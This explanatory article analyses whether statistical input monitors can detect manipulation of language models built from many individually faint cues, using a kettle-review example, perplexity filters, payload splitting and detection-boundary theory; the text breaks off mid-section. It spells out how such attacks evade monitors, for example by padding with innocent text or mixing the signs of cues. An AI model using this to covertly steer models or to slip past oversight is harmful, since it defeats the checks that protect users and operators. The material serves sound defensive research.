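# Can input monitors statistically detect manipulation built from many faint cues?

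## What is a manipulation made of many faint cues, and what does an input monitor see?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, respond to text from many sources, including user questions, web pages, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. Anyone who controls part of that text can try to steer the model, either by inserting a command or, less obviously, by filling the text with cues and no commands. A cue is any feature of the input that shifts what the model believes or does, even slightly, such as the order of two items or the choice between two synonyms. A faint-cue manipulation is an attack that combines the effects of many cues, each too weak to be suspicious alone. To guard against attacks, an operator can use an input monitor, a program that reads text before it reaches the model and decides whether to flag it. Whether such a monitor can detect faint-cue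 manipulation statistically is an open question, and there are few direct tests.

For example, a shopper might give an AI assistant a file of forty customer reviews, about 200 sentences in all, comparing kettle A with kettle B, and ask which to buy. The person who compiled the file prefers A. Every review describes a real experience, and no sentence addresses the assistant. But reviews that favour A come a little earlier on average, complaints about A say "a bit slow" where complaints about B say "slow", and praise for A tends to come at the end of a paragraph. Undoing any one of these choices probably wouldn't change the recommendation, but together they may tip it towards A.

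In *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey of attacks on AI agents through the material they read, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) call this category "Biased Phrasing, Framing & Contextual Priming". The attacker saturates a source with sentiment-laden or authoritative wording (their example is "the industry-standard solution"), and the agent's summary is biased in the same direction. The kettle file is milder because nothing in it is saturated. They expect even their own cases to be hard to detect, because such traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language", and they note that many of their categories still lack a standard benchmark.

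### Scores, thresholds and errors

A statistical monitor gives each text a numerical score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers need the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores over inputs that contain no attack. The null distribution also gives each input a p-value, which is the chance that an attack-free input would score at least as extremely.

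The false-positive rate is the share of innocent inputs the monitor flags. Recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of attacks it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so neither means much without the other. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random innocent input, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

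Suppose a monitor scores each sentence for how far it favours kettle A, and that scores for innocent review sentences are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that sentences in the tilted kettle file average 0.2. A typical tilted sentence then has a p-value of 0.42, meaning about two in five innocent sentences favour A at least as much. The AUROC for single sentences is 0.56.

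A monitor that judges each sentence alone can hardly detect this tilt. If it flags every sentence with a p-value under 0.01, it will flag about two sentences in an ordinary file of 200, and 87% of ordinary files will have at least one flag. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1% of files, it must flag only sentences with a p-value below about 1 in 20,000. The tilted file contains such a sentence about 2% of the time, so the monitor does little better than flagging 1% of files at random, which would catch 1% of the tilted ones.

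The monitor detects more when it adds up the same scores. Over 200 sentences, the tilt totals 40 points, while innocent totals have a standard deviation of about 14. At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall rises to about 69%. This gain is the reason to look for a statistical signature, but it depends on generous assumptions. The monitor must score toward the kettle the compiler prefers, the sentences must vary independently, and innocent files must average zero. The last assumption fails if kettle A is the better kettle, because honest reviews will favor it too.

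### Perplexity

The best-known general-purpose score needs no guess about the attacker's aim. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, averaged per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a text *X* of *n* tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(X) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high.

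Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built two filters based on perplexity. One compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold. The other cuts the prompt into short windows, ten tokens long in their main setting, and flags the prompt if any window is too improbable. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger it. Such filters are designed to detect strange strings, not harmful requests in good English.

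The kettle file isn't either. In every window, its sentences are like those shoppers write. Suppose the compiler replaced one token in twenty with one to which the model assigns half the probability, and the other tokens kept their probabilities. Perplexity would rise from 20 to about 20.7, and reviews by two honest people could easily differ by that much.

Some cues have weak effects but are still easy to see. One misspelling may barely change a model's answer and is no cause for suspicion, but a text with fifteen is easy to spot with any spelling checker. An attacker who instead changes word order and swaps in synonyms leaves no spelling errors to find.

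### Stacked cues and split instructions

Faint-cue manipulation is easy to confuse with a split instruction, in which an attacker cuts one command into harmless-looking fragments and relies on the model to put them back together. *AttackEval* (2026), a study of prompt injection (the smuggling of instructions into text that a model reads), calls this payload splitting and says it is particularly effective against classifiers that examine a single input. Franklin and colleagues describe a version for teams of agents, in which the fragments sit in separate web pages, emails or calendar notes until the agents pool what they have read. They consider this version more hypothetical for now, and support it with experiments on backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a model that activate only when all the keys are present.

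No single cue is essential to an additive attack, whereas a split instruction needs every fragment. The most direct evidence is in *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026). In one example, a twenty-sentence story about a walk in the woods came before an unrelated question about whether the model, Gemma-2-9B, was conscious. Choosing among paraphrases of the story's sentences moved the probability of a "yes" from 0.00 to 1.00. The effective number of contributing sentences, which would be 20 if all counted equally and 1 if a single sentence produced the whole effect, was 17.6. In another example, where the cues were fields of technical metadata, the figure was only 4.0 out of 12. One field accounted for a large share of the effect, so a monitor would have a better chance of detecting such an attack.

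Reading the fragments of a split instruction together helps a defender, because they add up to a command that a classifier could recognise. The kettle file contains only kettle reviews, so reading it as a whole reveals no such command. If a defender deletes a tenth of the text at random, an instruction split into five fragments survives intact with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%, and otherwise fails, whereas the kettle file loses only about a tenth of its tilt.

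Most published tests concern split instructions or fluent attacks in general, which use ordinary-looking language with normal perplexity. In *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, the attacker always inserts text with an instruction of its own, for example to promote a product. The case nearest to the kettle file, which the paper describes as fundamentally hard, is an injected task that matches what the user asked for anyway. The attack then reduces to disinformation, and many defences stop working. Even then, the monitor's target is a distinct inserted passage. *TRACE* (2026), which covers attacks over several turns of conversation, labels five known attack types by "manipulation cues" such as gradual escalation, claims of authority and obfuscation. A careful reader can point to and name these tactics, but the kettle file contains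 nothing a reader could identify that way.

These tests are still partly relevant to additive attacks. The false-positive rates they measure on ordinary text apply fully, because those rates don't depend on the attack a monitor is meant to catch. Some failures carry over too. For example, a perplexity filter that passes a fluent command will also pass a fluent review. High recall may not carry over, because a classifier may have achieved it by detecting imperative verbs or a conversation's drift towards a forbidden topic, and a set of kettle reviews would contain neither.

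### Where the cues can sit

The simplest place for these cues is a single text, where the writer can use order and length as well as wording. The cues differ a good deal in strength. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports how accurately models choose among candidates before and after someone adds a biasing feature. Manipulating position changed the accuracy of four models by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and one of them improved. Adding a prestigious affiliation to an academic paper cut accuracy by as much as 32.5%. By these numbers, position is a faint cue and affiliation is a strong one that a monitor could search for by name.

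Models also shift the emphasis of reviews when there is no attacker. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that when Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo summarised Amazon reviews, between 6.2% and 7.4% of the summaries turned a positive framing into a neutral one. For the small model Phi-3-mini, the figure was 21.2%. These are old models, but the finding is a reason not to infer from a lopsided summary that someone tampered with the file.

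An attacker can also spread cues over the turns of a conversation, or over documents that a model retrieves. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' stated beliefs shift as they converse and read. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift, but debate is open argument, so this is weak evidence about faint cues. The reading experiment is more relevant because models read long political texts without being asked to change their minds. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions, and for conservative texts the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Shifts were smaller when models chose their own sources (1.7% for GPT-5). These experiments show that ordinary-looking text can shift a model's stated beliefs substantially as it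 accumulates, but they involved no attacker and no attempt to detect the influence.

Spreading the cues across messages makes detection harder, because the monitor may never score them all together. Suppose the kettle reviews arrive as forty messages of five sentences each, and the monitor adds up the scores within each message, then discards them. The tilt then shifts each message's total by an average of 1 point, against a standard deviation of 2.2. At a 1% false-positive rate per message, the monitor flags about 3% of the tilted messages. Retrieved documents can also make detection harder, because the attacker may have written only a few of them and the innocent ones dilute the total.

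Finally, faint cues can be spread across training data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) starts from experiments in which datasets passed on signals that no individual datapoint reveals. This is the same statistical problem on a larger scale, but input monitors don't process training data, so finding these cues falls to whoever audits the training set.

### Spam filters and image classifiers

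The idea that many innocuous features can add up to a successful attack is older than language models. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied filters that score an email as a sum over its words. In the naive Bayes version, which treats words as independent of one another, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})},$$

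and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Words more common in legitimate mail count as negative. Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on about half a million Hotmail messages and asked how much each word helps a spammer. An average "good" word supplied about 2% of what the median blocked message needed to get through. With well-chosen lists of 150 words or fewer, spammers could get half of the blocked spam past either filter. If they could send test messages and watch the result, 30 words were enough. Random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, since spam was already full of them. In this case the attack works on the monitor itself, whereas the kettle file targets the model behind it. A monitor that adds up evidence offers both openings.

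In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, and an attacker changes each input by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight. If the weights have average size *m*, the output moves by ε*mn*, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and an image has many pixels. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking material, because the model responds to the signal that lines up with its weights even when other signals are far stronger. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it. In their best-known example, changes about as small as the last bit of an 8-bit image altered a network's classification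 of a photograph. An attacker can't change text by such small amounts and has to replace whole words or sentences. A language model also does much more than take one weighted sum.

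## How can cues too faint to notice change what a model does?

Although a language model does far more than take one weighted sum, small influences on its conclusions can still add up, and the natural scale for adding them is log-odds. The odds of a conclusion are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For a conclusion *c*, its opposite *c′* and cues *x*₁ to *xₙ*,

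$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(c'\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{p(x_i\mid c')}.$$

Suppose the shopping assistant starts with a 1% probability that kettle A is the better buy, and each cue in the file multiplies the odds by 1.1. To reach even odds, the cues must multiply them by 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1 = 4.595 / 0.0953, or about 48 cues. The probability is 49.5% with 48 cues and 51.9% with 49. Another 47 cues would raise it to 99%.

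Cues of equal strength have unequal effects on the probability. The first raises it from 1% to 1.1%, while the 49th raises it by 2.4 points. After 24 cues, half of what the compiler needs, the probability is still only 9%. If the assistant names the likelier kettle, its answer stays the same through 48 cues and changes at the 49th. In a file with 60 cues, deleting any one of them wouldn't change the answer, so a defender who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

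The formula assumes that the cues are independent in the sense that, if you already knew which kettle was better, seeing one cue wouldn't help you predict the next. If they aren't independent, each cue's likelihood ratio has to take account of the earlier cues, and later cues may add much less evidence. The cues in the kettle file aren't independent, because one compiler chose them all. A reader who knew this would treat them as roughly one piece of evidence, namely that the compiler prefers A. The manipulation works to the extent that the assistant counts the cues separately.

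An ideal Bayesian can't expect new evidence to shift its belief in a particular direction, because its updated belief, averaged over the evidence that might arrive, must equal its starting belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test language models by checking whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the update, which it shouldn't. An attacker who can reliably push a model one way is therefore exploiting either a mistake in how the model updates or a false assumption about where the text came from.

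### How evenly models weigh evidence

In experiments that measure belief after each piece of evidence, models only partly fit the formula. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, one at a time, and recorded the change in log-odds after each. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, every model moved in the right direction on supporting and refuting results and only slightly on inconclusive ones. But the models also made larger updates than the results justified, and their updates depended on the order of the results, and an attacker could use both flaws.

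Order can matter even when every item should count equally. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested seven open models by showing them letters one per turn and asking which of two target letters had appeared more often. The last few letters counted far more than those in the middle when the models answered directly, but the weights became nearly uniform when they reasoned in writing first. So a model that answers at once may ignore many cues in the middle of a file, and reasoning might restore their influence. It's uncertain whether reasoning would do this for faint cues, because the models evened out the weights by recounting the letters, and a model can't list cues it has no reason to single out.

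*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much a single remark from a user changes a model's answers to moral questions. An insult or a bare expression of doubt shifted the answers by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points on average, against 12 to 13 points for an opposing opinion. For a model starting at even odds, a shift of 1.8 to 2.9 points multiplies the odds by 1.07 to 1.12, so the factor of 1.1 above is a plausible size for a weak cue. However, the remarks were easy to see, and their effects were irregular. In four of the nine models that responded to opinions, a more confident opinion didn't have a steadily larger effect, and rewording one hedged disagreement changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by about 20 points. An attacker therefore can't assume that a cue will have the same strength after a small edit or on a different model.

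### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain the effect of altered images. Each input changes only slightly, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs changed. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is the log-odds, so each altered input acts like one of the kettle cues. Changes aligned with the weights move the sum much further than random ones. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If all the weights were the same size, 784 aligned changes would move the sum by 784 units, while the same number with random signs would typically move it by about 28, the square root of 784.

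Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. A shift that large is visible, so the digits show how changes add up, but the evidence for invisible changes comes from larger photographs. Training on random noise also did little to protect against aligned changes. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After training on altered digits it misclassified 17.9%, but after training on random noise of the same size it still misclassified 86% to 90%.

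Later work disputes the claim that real networks are linear enough for this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how image networks behave along the path from a normal image to its adversarially altered version. The two images didn't lie in the same linear region, and the path between them was more non-linear than a path in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives some experimental support for the linear account, but notes that linear classifiers don't always suffer from such attacks. These findings count against linearity as the full explanation of adversarial images. A faint-cue attack can still work without exact linearity, as long as most of the cues keep pushing the model the same way when they occur together.

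For text, the best evidence that faint cues can change a model's behavior comes from Boix-Adsera and Tessler, who tested 16 models. For the prompts with the most extreme effects, the effective number of contributing cues was generally well above one across models and types of cue. The influence was therefore spread across multiple cues, though this doesn't show that their log-odds added exactly.

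### Evidence from many examples

The closest test of the additive formula on language models used worked examples. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would. The experimenters then asked a new question and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer. They proposed that after *N* examples this probability is

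$$p(N)=\sigma\!\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *b* is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast further examples lose force. The function σ, called a sigmoid, converts log-odds back into a probability and has an S shape. The power of *N* comes from assuming that the *n*th example contributes an amount proportional to *n*^(−α). Adding up those contributions gives a total that grows as *N*^(1−α).

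If α is 0, every example counts in full and the formula is the one for independent cues. With larger values, manipulation takes many more cues. In the kettle example, with a start at 1% and γ equal to ln 1.1, the compiler needs about 48 cues for even odds when α is 0, about 127 when α is 0.2, and about 2,300 when α is 0.5. These values of α are only illustrations, but a small departure from independence can double or triple the length of an attack.

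The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas that the model would not normally adopt: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 randomly drawn sequences. They also varied the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds:

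$$\log\text{-odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where *m* is the steering strength and *a* its effect per unit. They fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each model and dataset, to 725 averages each time. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, on data left out of the fitting, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicts the number of examples at which the persona becomes the likelier source of the answer:

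$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

These predictions correlated with the measured turning points at 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the same three models. In a task without personas, where the examples swapped the labels of financial sentences, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.96. It was 0.87 for traits to which the models already gave a higher probability. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was again 0.98, and the model adopted a persona after only a few examples, so greater capability didn't make it more resistant here.

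The formula fits a great deal of data with four parameters, but it was tested more narrowly than the correlations suggest. Bigelow and colleagues held out whole bands of steering strength but fitted the formula to data for every number of examples. The scores therefore show that the formula generalises to new steering strengths, but are weaker evidence about whether it extrapolates to much longer prompts. The fits also describe averages over many random sequences, whereas an attacker needs a prediction for one particular text, which can depart from the average curve.

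A good fit also doesn't show what the model is doing. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of sigmoid on a different task. Llama-3.1-8B read long sequences of words, produced by moving at random between linked words in a hidden network of 16, and had to predict a valid next word. The network was arranged as either a grid or a ring. The model could succeed by inferring the layout, as a Bayesian would, or by copying, which means finding earlier appearances of the current word and predicting whatever came after them.

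Kowalyshyn and colleagues found evidence for both. When the text mixed grid and ring sequences equally, the model's internal state represented the two layouts separately, which simple copying wouldn't be expected to produce. Transplanting activations from late in the network during a run on grid text into a run on ring text transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including for pairs of words that had never appeared together in the ring text. But the effect on these unseen pairs appeared in later layers than the overall effect, which suggests that copied pairs still mattered. One of the curve fits hit the edge of its allowed range, so its parameters are less reliable than the activation experiments.

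Copying needs a repeated pattern, and 48 different small choices of wording and order may not contain one. The persona curves are therefore a poor guide to a file of unlike cues if copying produces most of the growth in *N*^(1−α). They are more relevant if inference produces it, because the model can then combine different kinds of evidence for one conclusion.

### Deliberate persuasion and ordinary reading

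In the persona experiments, the prompt showed the model how to answer. Geng and colleagues instead studied text that argued or informed. They asked a model the same question before and after it debated, was exposed to persuasion, read, or did research. For debate and persuasion, they used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. For reading and research, they used 51 survey questions on politics, along with writings by or about 14 political and historical figures and topics, up to 80,000 words at a time. The table gives the share of stated beliefs that changed for the four models that did all four activities.

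| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Assigned reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Every model changed its answers more often after argument than after reading, but the questions also differed, so persuasion doesn't explain the whole gap. Reading is the case closer to the kettle file, and even there the share of changed answers overstates how far the model moved in one direction. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but the net movement was 7.2 points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. Many of the changes cancelled out, as random changes to an image do.

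The effect of length also varied. Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds, while the actions the models chose in tasks with tools kept changing as the conversation went on. A defender who watches only what a model says it believes could miss those later changes. With progressive texts, shifts came early or not at all, and reading 80,000 tokens had little more effect than reading 5,000. Steady accumulation, which appeared with conservative texts, is therefore only one of several patterns.

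Geng and colleagues also looked for the sentences responsible, using a handful of texts and topics. When they blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to the question, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after conservative reading, the same as with the full text. It also changed 90% when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, and 77% when it read only ten. They concluded that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. A better reading is that the texts were redundant, since either the relevant sentences or the rest was enough. This redundancy helps an attacker, because a monitor could remove the most suspicious sentences and still leave the influence intact.

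### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of accumulating evidence into a theorem. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

$$P=q\,P_{-}+(1-q)\,P_{+},$$

where *q* is the initial weight of the ill-behaved source *P*₋. Reading a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. A sentence that *P*₋ would be likelier to write than *P*₊ raises the odds of *P*₋. If sentences drawn from *P*₋ add at least β to the log-odds on average, then some prompt of

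$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{q}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as *P*₋, to within ε on a scale from −1 to 1. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer lowers *q*, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/*q*. Unless training removes the behaviour completely, a long enough prompt can bring it back.

The framework can score any behaviour, including how far an answer favours kettle A. With *q* at 1%, ε at 0.1 and β at ln 1.1, the formula gives 87 sentences. This is more than the 48 needed for even odds because the theorem requires near-certainty. Halving β doubles the required length, so an attacker with room for more text can make each sentence weaker.

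Anyone can write a model as a mixture, but the theorem also makes the demanding assumptions that *P*₋ stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from *P*₊ however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and compared it with the original. Each sentence from the disagreeable copy added about 20 to the log-odds in that copy's favor, multiplying the odds by almost 500 million. In a related test, about three sentences were enough to make the original model misbehave, close to the theory's estimate. These experiments support the mechanism for blatant sentences, which shift the log-odds about 200 times as much as the kettle cues.

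The requirement that β be constant is easier to relax. Wolf and colleagues show that the argument still holds if the evidence per sentence falls as *n*^(−η), where *n* is the text's length and η is below 1. The total evidence then grows as *n*^(1−η), the same form that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their data. If the evidence per sentence fell faster than 1/*n*, the total would level off, and a model could be safe from prompts of any length.

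Opposing text forces the attacker to write more. When the operator puts a prompt encouraging good behaviour first, the length at which the attack is guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence against *P*₋, which the attacker has to outweigh. Honest reviews in favour of kettle B would have the same effect. However, the mathematics may not apply to real prompts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier proof that an ideal predictor learns from its prompt in a Bayesian way. The proof holds for particular kinds of artificial data and isn't a theorem about ordinary language.

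### From plain examples to faint cues

In most of these experiments, a person reading the prompt could identify the influence. The persona examples show an assistant endorsing manipulative statements, the political books take open positions, and the disagreeable sentences are easy to recognize as such. None of these studies tuned its material to be faint, or measured both how suspicious each item looked and how much it changed the model's behavior.

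The extrapolation from strong items to weak ones could fail if models ignore differences below a certain size. The kettle arithmetic assumes that a cue worth a factor of 1.1 has the same effect when combined with others, but if the model ignores each cue, all 48 together have no effect. The results of Boix-Adsera and Tessler are evidence against a general cut-off, because many individually weak cues did combine in their prompts. But their questions were short forced choices, such as picking one of two digits, and nothing in the prompt, including the cues, gave any information about which to pick. A shopper's assistant has real evidence about kettles from forty reviews, and the cues have to compete with it.

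## How many weak signals must there be, and how strong, before any test can find them?

A cue that shifts a model's answer may shift a monitor's score by a lot, a little or not at all. When scores do shift, statistical theory from other fields can give the number and size of shifts a test needs to tell them from chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, considered problems such as covert radio traffic, which slightly raises the power at a few frequencies not known in advance. Detecting faint cues in a text is the same problem, because the attacker leaves most of the monitor's many scores unchanged and which scores have moved is unknown.

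### The sparse-mixture model

Let a monitor compute *n* scores for a text, one for each token, sentence or other unit. On innocent text, the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In an attacked text, each score has a small probability ε of coming from a cue, and the scores of cues have mean μ:

$$H_0: X_i\sim N(0,1),\qquad H_1: X_i\sim(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(\mu,1).$$

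If ε and μ stayed fixed while the text grew, almost any sensible test would succeed in the end. The theory therefore makes the cues rarer as *n* grows, and sets their strength so that the problem stays hard:

$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

The exponent β measures how rare the cues are. Among *n* scores, about *n*^(1−β) come from cues, so with 10,000 scores a β of 0.25 means 1,000 cues, 0.5 means 100 and 0.8 means about 6. *r* measures a cue's strength relative to the largest score innocent text is likely to produce, roughly √(2 log *n*). When *r* is below 1, a typical cue scores lower than the highest-scoring innocent unit, so it doesn't stand out.

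The statistician Yuri Ingster found in 1997 that this problem has a sharp threshold, the detection boundary. In the notation of Donoho and Jin, it is

$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

If *r* is above ρ*(β), the best possible test makes almost no errors once *n* is large enough. If *r* is below it, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to almost 1 for every test, so no test does much better than flagging texts at random. The best possible test is the likelihood ratio test, which computes how much more probable the whole set of scores is with cues than without them. It requires the values of β and *r* in advance, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

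The same curve appears in other problems. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) studies how to sort items into classes when only a few of many measured features are useful, and recovers the curve as a limiting case.

### Why the best evidence can lie at twice the shift

One might expect a monitor to do best by looking near μ, where the scores of cues are most common. But innocent scores are common there too. Suppose the monitor counts the scores above some cut-off *t*, and there are *k* cues. The number of cues above *t* falls roughly as exp(−(*t*−μ)²/2) as the cut-off rises, and the number of innocent scores falls as exp(−*t*²/2). The monitor can subtract the innocent count it expects, so only the random variation in that count hides the cues. This variation is about the square root of the count, so it falls more slowly, as exp(−*t*²/4). The ratio of excess to noise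 is then about

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt n}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{4}-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2}\right).$$

The exponent is largest at *t* = 2μ. At that cut-off few cues remain, but innocent scores have thinned out even more.

Both halves of the boundary follow from this. At *t* = 2μ the ratio equals *n* to the power *r* − (β − ½), which grows with *n* only if *r* exceeds β − ½. This argument stops working at *r* = ¼, when 2μ passes √(2 log *n*). Innocent scores hardly ever reach that level, so raising *t* further gains nothing. The monitor should then set *t* to √(2 log *n*), and it needs only a few cues to reach it. The expected number of cues that do is *n* to the power 1 − β − (1 − √*r*)², which grows with *n* if *r* exceeds (1 − √(1−β))². The two formulas agree at β = ¾.

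Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores with 1,000 cues of strength 2.04. At a cut-off of 2.04, about 20,900 innocent scores should remain, and the roughly 500 cues above it produce an excess of 3.4 times the noise. At 4.07, twice the shift, only 21 cues and 23 innocent scores remain, and the ratio rises to 4.3. The ratio actually peaks at 4.7, at a cut-off of about 3.4. The approximation puts the peak too far out because it drops factors that change slowly with *t*, which still matter with a million scores.

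### When the cues are common

If each cue is very weak, an attacker needs many of them, so faint-cue manipulation fits best in the dense case, where β is below ½ and there are more than √*n* cues. The extremes then hold little information, and the natural choice is the sum test, which adds up all the scores. If *k* cues each raise a score by *d* standard deviations, the total rises by *kd*. Innocent totals have a standard deviation of √*n*, so in standard units the total rises by

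$$z=\frac{kd}{\sqrt n}.$$

If 1,000 of 10,000 scores each contain a cue of strength 0.3, *z* is 3, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 75% of such texts. If the cues have strength 0.1, *z* is 1 and the monitor would catch 9%. Even a cue of 0.3 is faint, since 38% of innocent scores are higher than a typical score containing one.

No test does much better in this case. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, gave each cue a strength of *n*^(s−½) and proved that every test fails in the limit if *s* is below β. If *s* is above β, the *t*-test, a sum test that estimates the spread of the scores from the data, succeeds. In their notation *z* equals *n*^(s−β), so the condition for success is that *z* grows with the length of the text. In one of their simulated series, the number of cues went from 40 among 100 scores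 to 63,096 among a million, while each cue's strength fell from 0.50 to 0.13. Even so, *z* rose from 2.0 to 7.9, and the power of every test they tried in that series rose quickly.

Making a text four times as long doubles *z* if cues make up a fixed share of it, but halves *z* if the attacker pads a fixed number of cues with innocent material. The kettle compiler needed about 48 cues to bring the shopping assistant to even odds. Among 200 sentence scores, a sum test reaches a *z* of 3 if each of those cues moves its score by 0.9 standard deviations. Among 10,000 scores, each cue would have to move its score by 6.25 standard deviations. Padding therefore helps the attacker, as long as the model still responds to the cues.

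The sum test also depends on the cues pushing the score in the same direction. A monitor that doesn't know the direction can flag totals that are either unusually high or unusually low, which lowers recall only from 75% to 66% in the example with a *z* of 3. Cues that push in both directions are a much bigger problem, because their shifts cancel in the total. This happens, for example, when the score measures how improbable each word is and the attacker has swapped in some rarer words and some more common ones. The monitor can add up squared scores instead, but then *z* is only *kd*²/√(2*n*), which is 0.64 for 1,000 cues of 0.3. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2014) shows that this loss is unavoidable in the dense case. By its formulas, the boundary for 1,000 cues among 10,000 scores lies at a strength of 0.1 if all the cues have the same sign and at 0.32 if half of them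 are reversed. When cues are rare, mixing the signs doesn't move the boundary.

### When the cues are rare

An attacker who uses fewer, stronger cues can escape the sum test. Among 10,000 scores, 40 cues would need a strength of 7.5 each to produce a *z* of 3, and 6 cues would need a strength of 50 each. The usual alternative is the largest-score test, which flags the text if any single score is too extreme. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, the monitor divides that rate by the number of scores, a step called the Bonferroni correction. With 10,000 scores, it flags only p-values below one in a million, which corresponds to scores above about 4.75.

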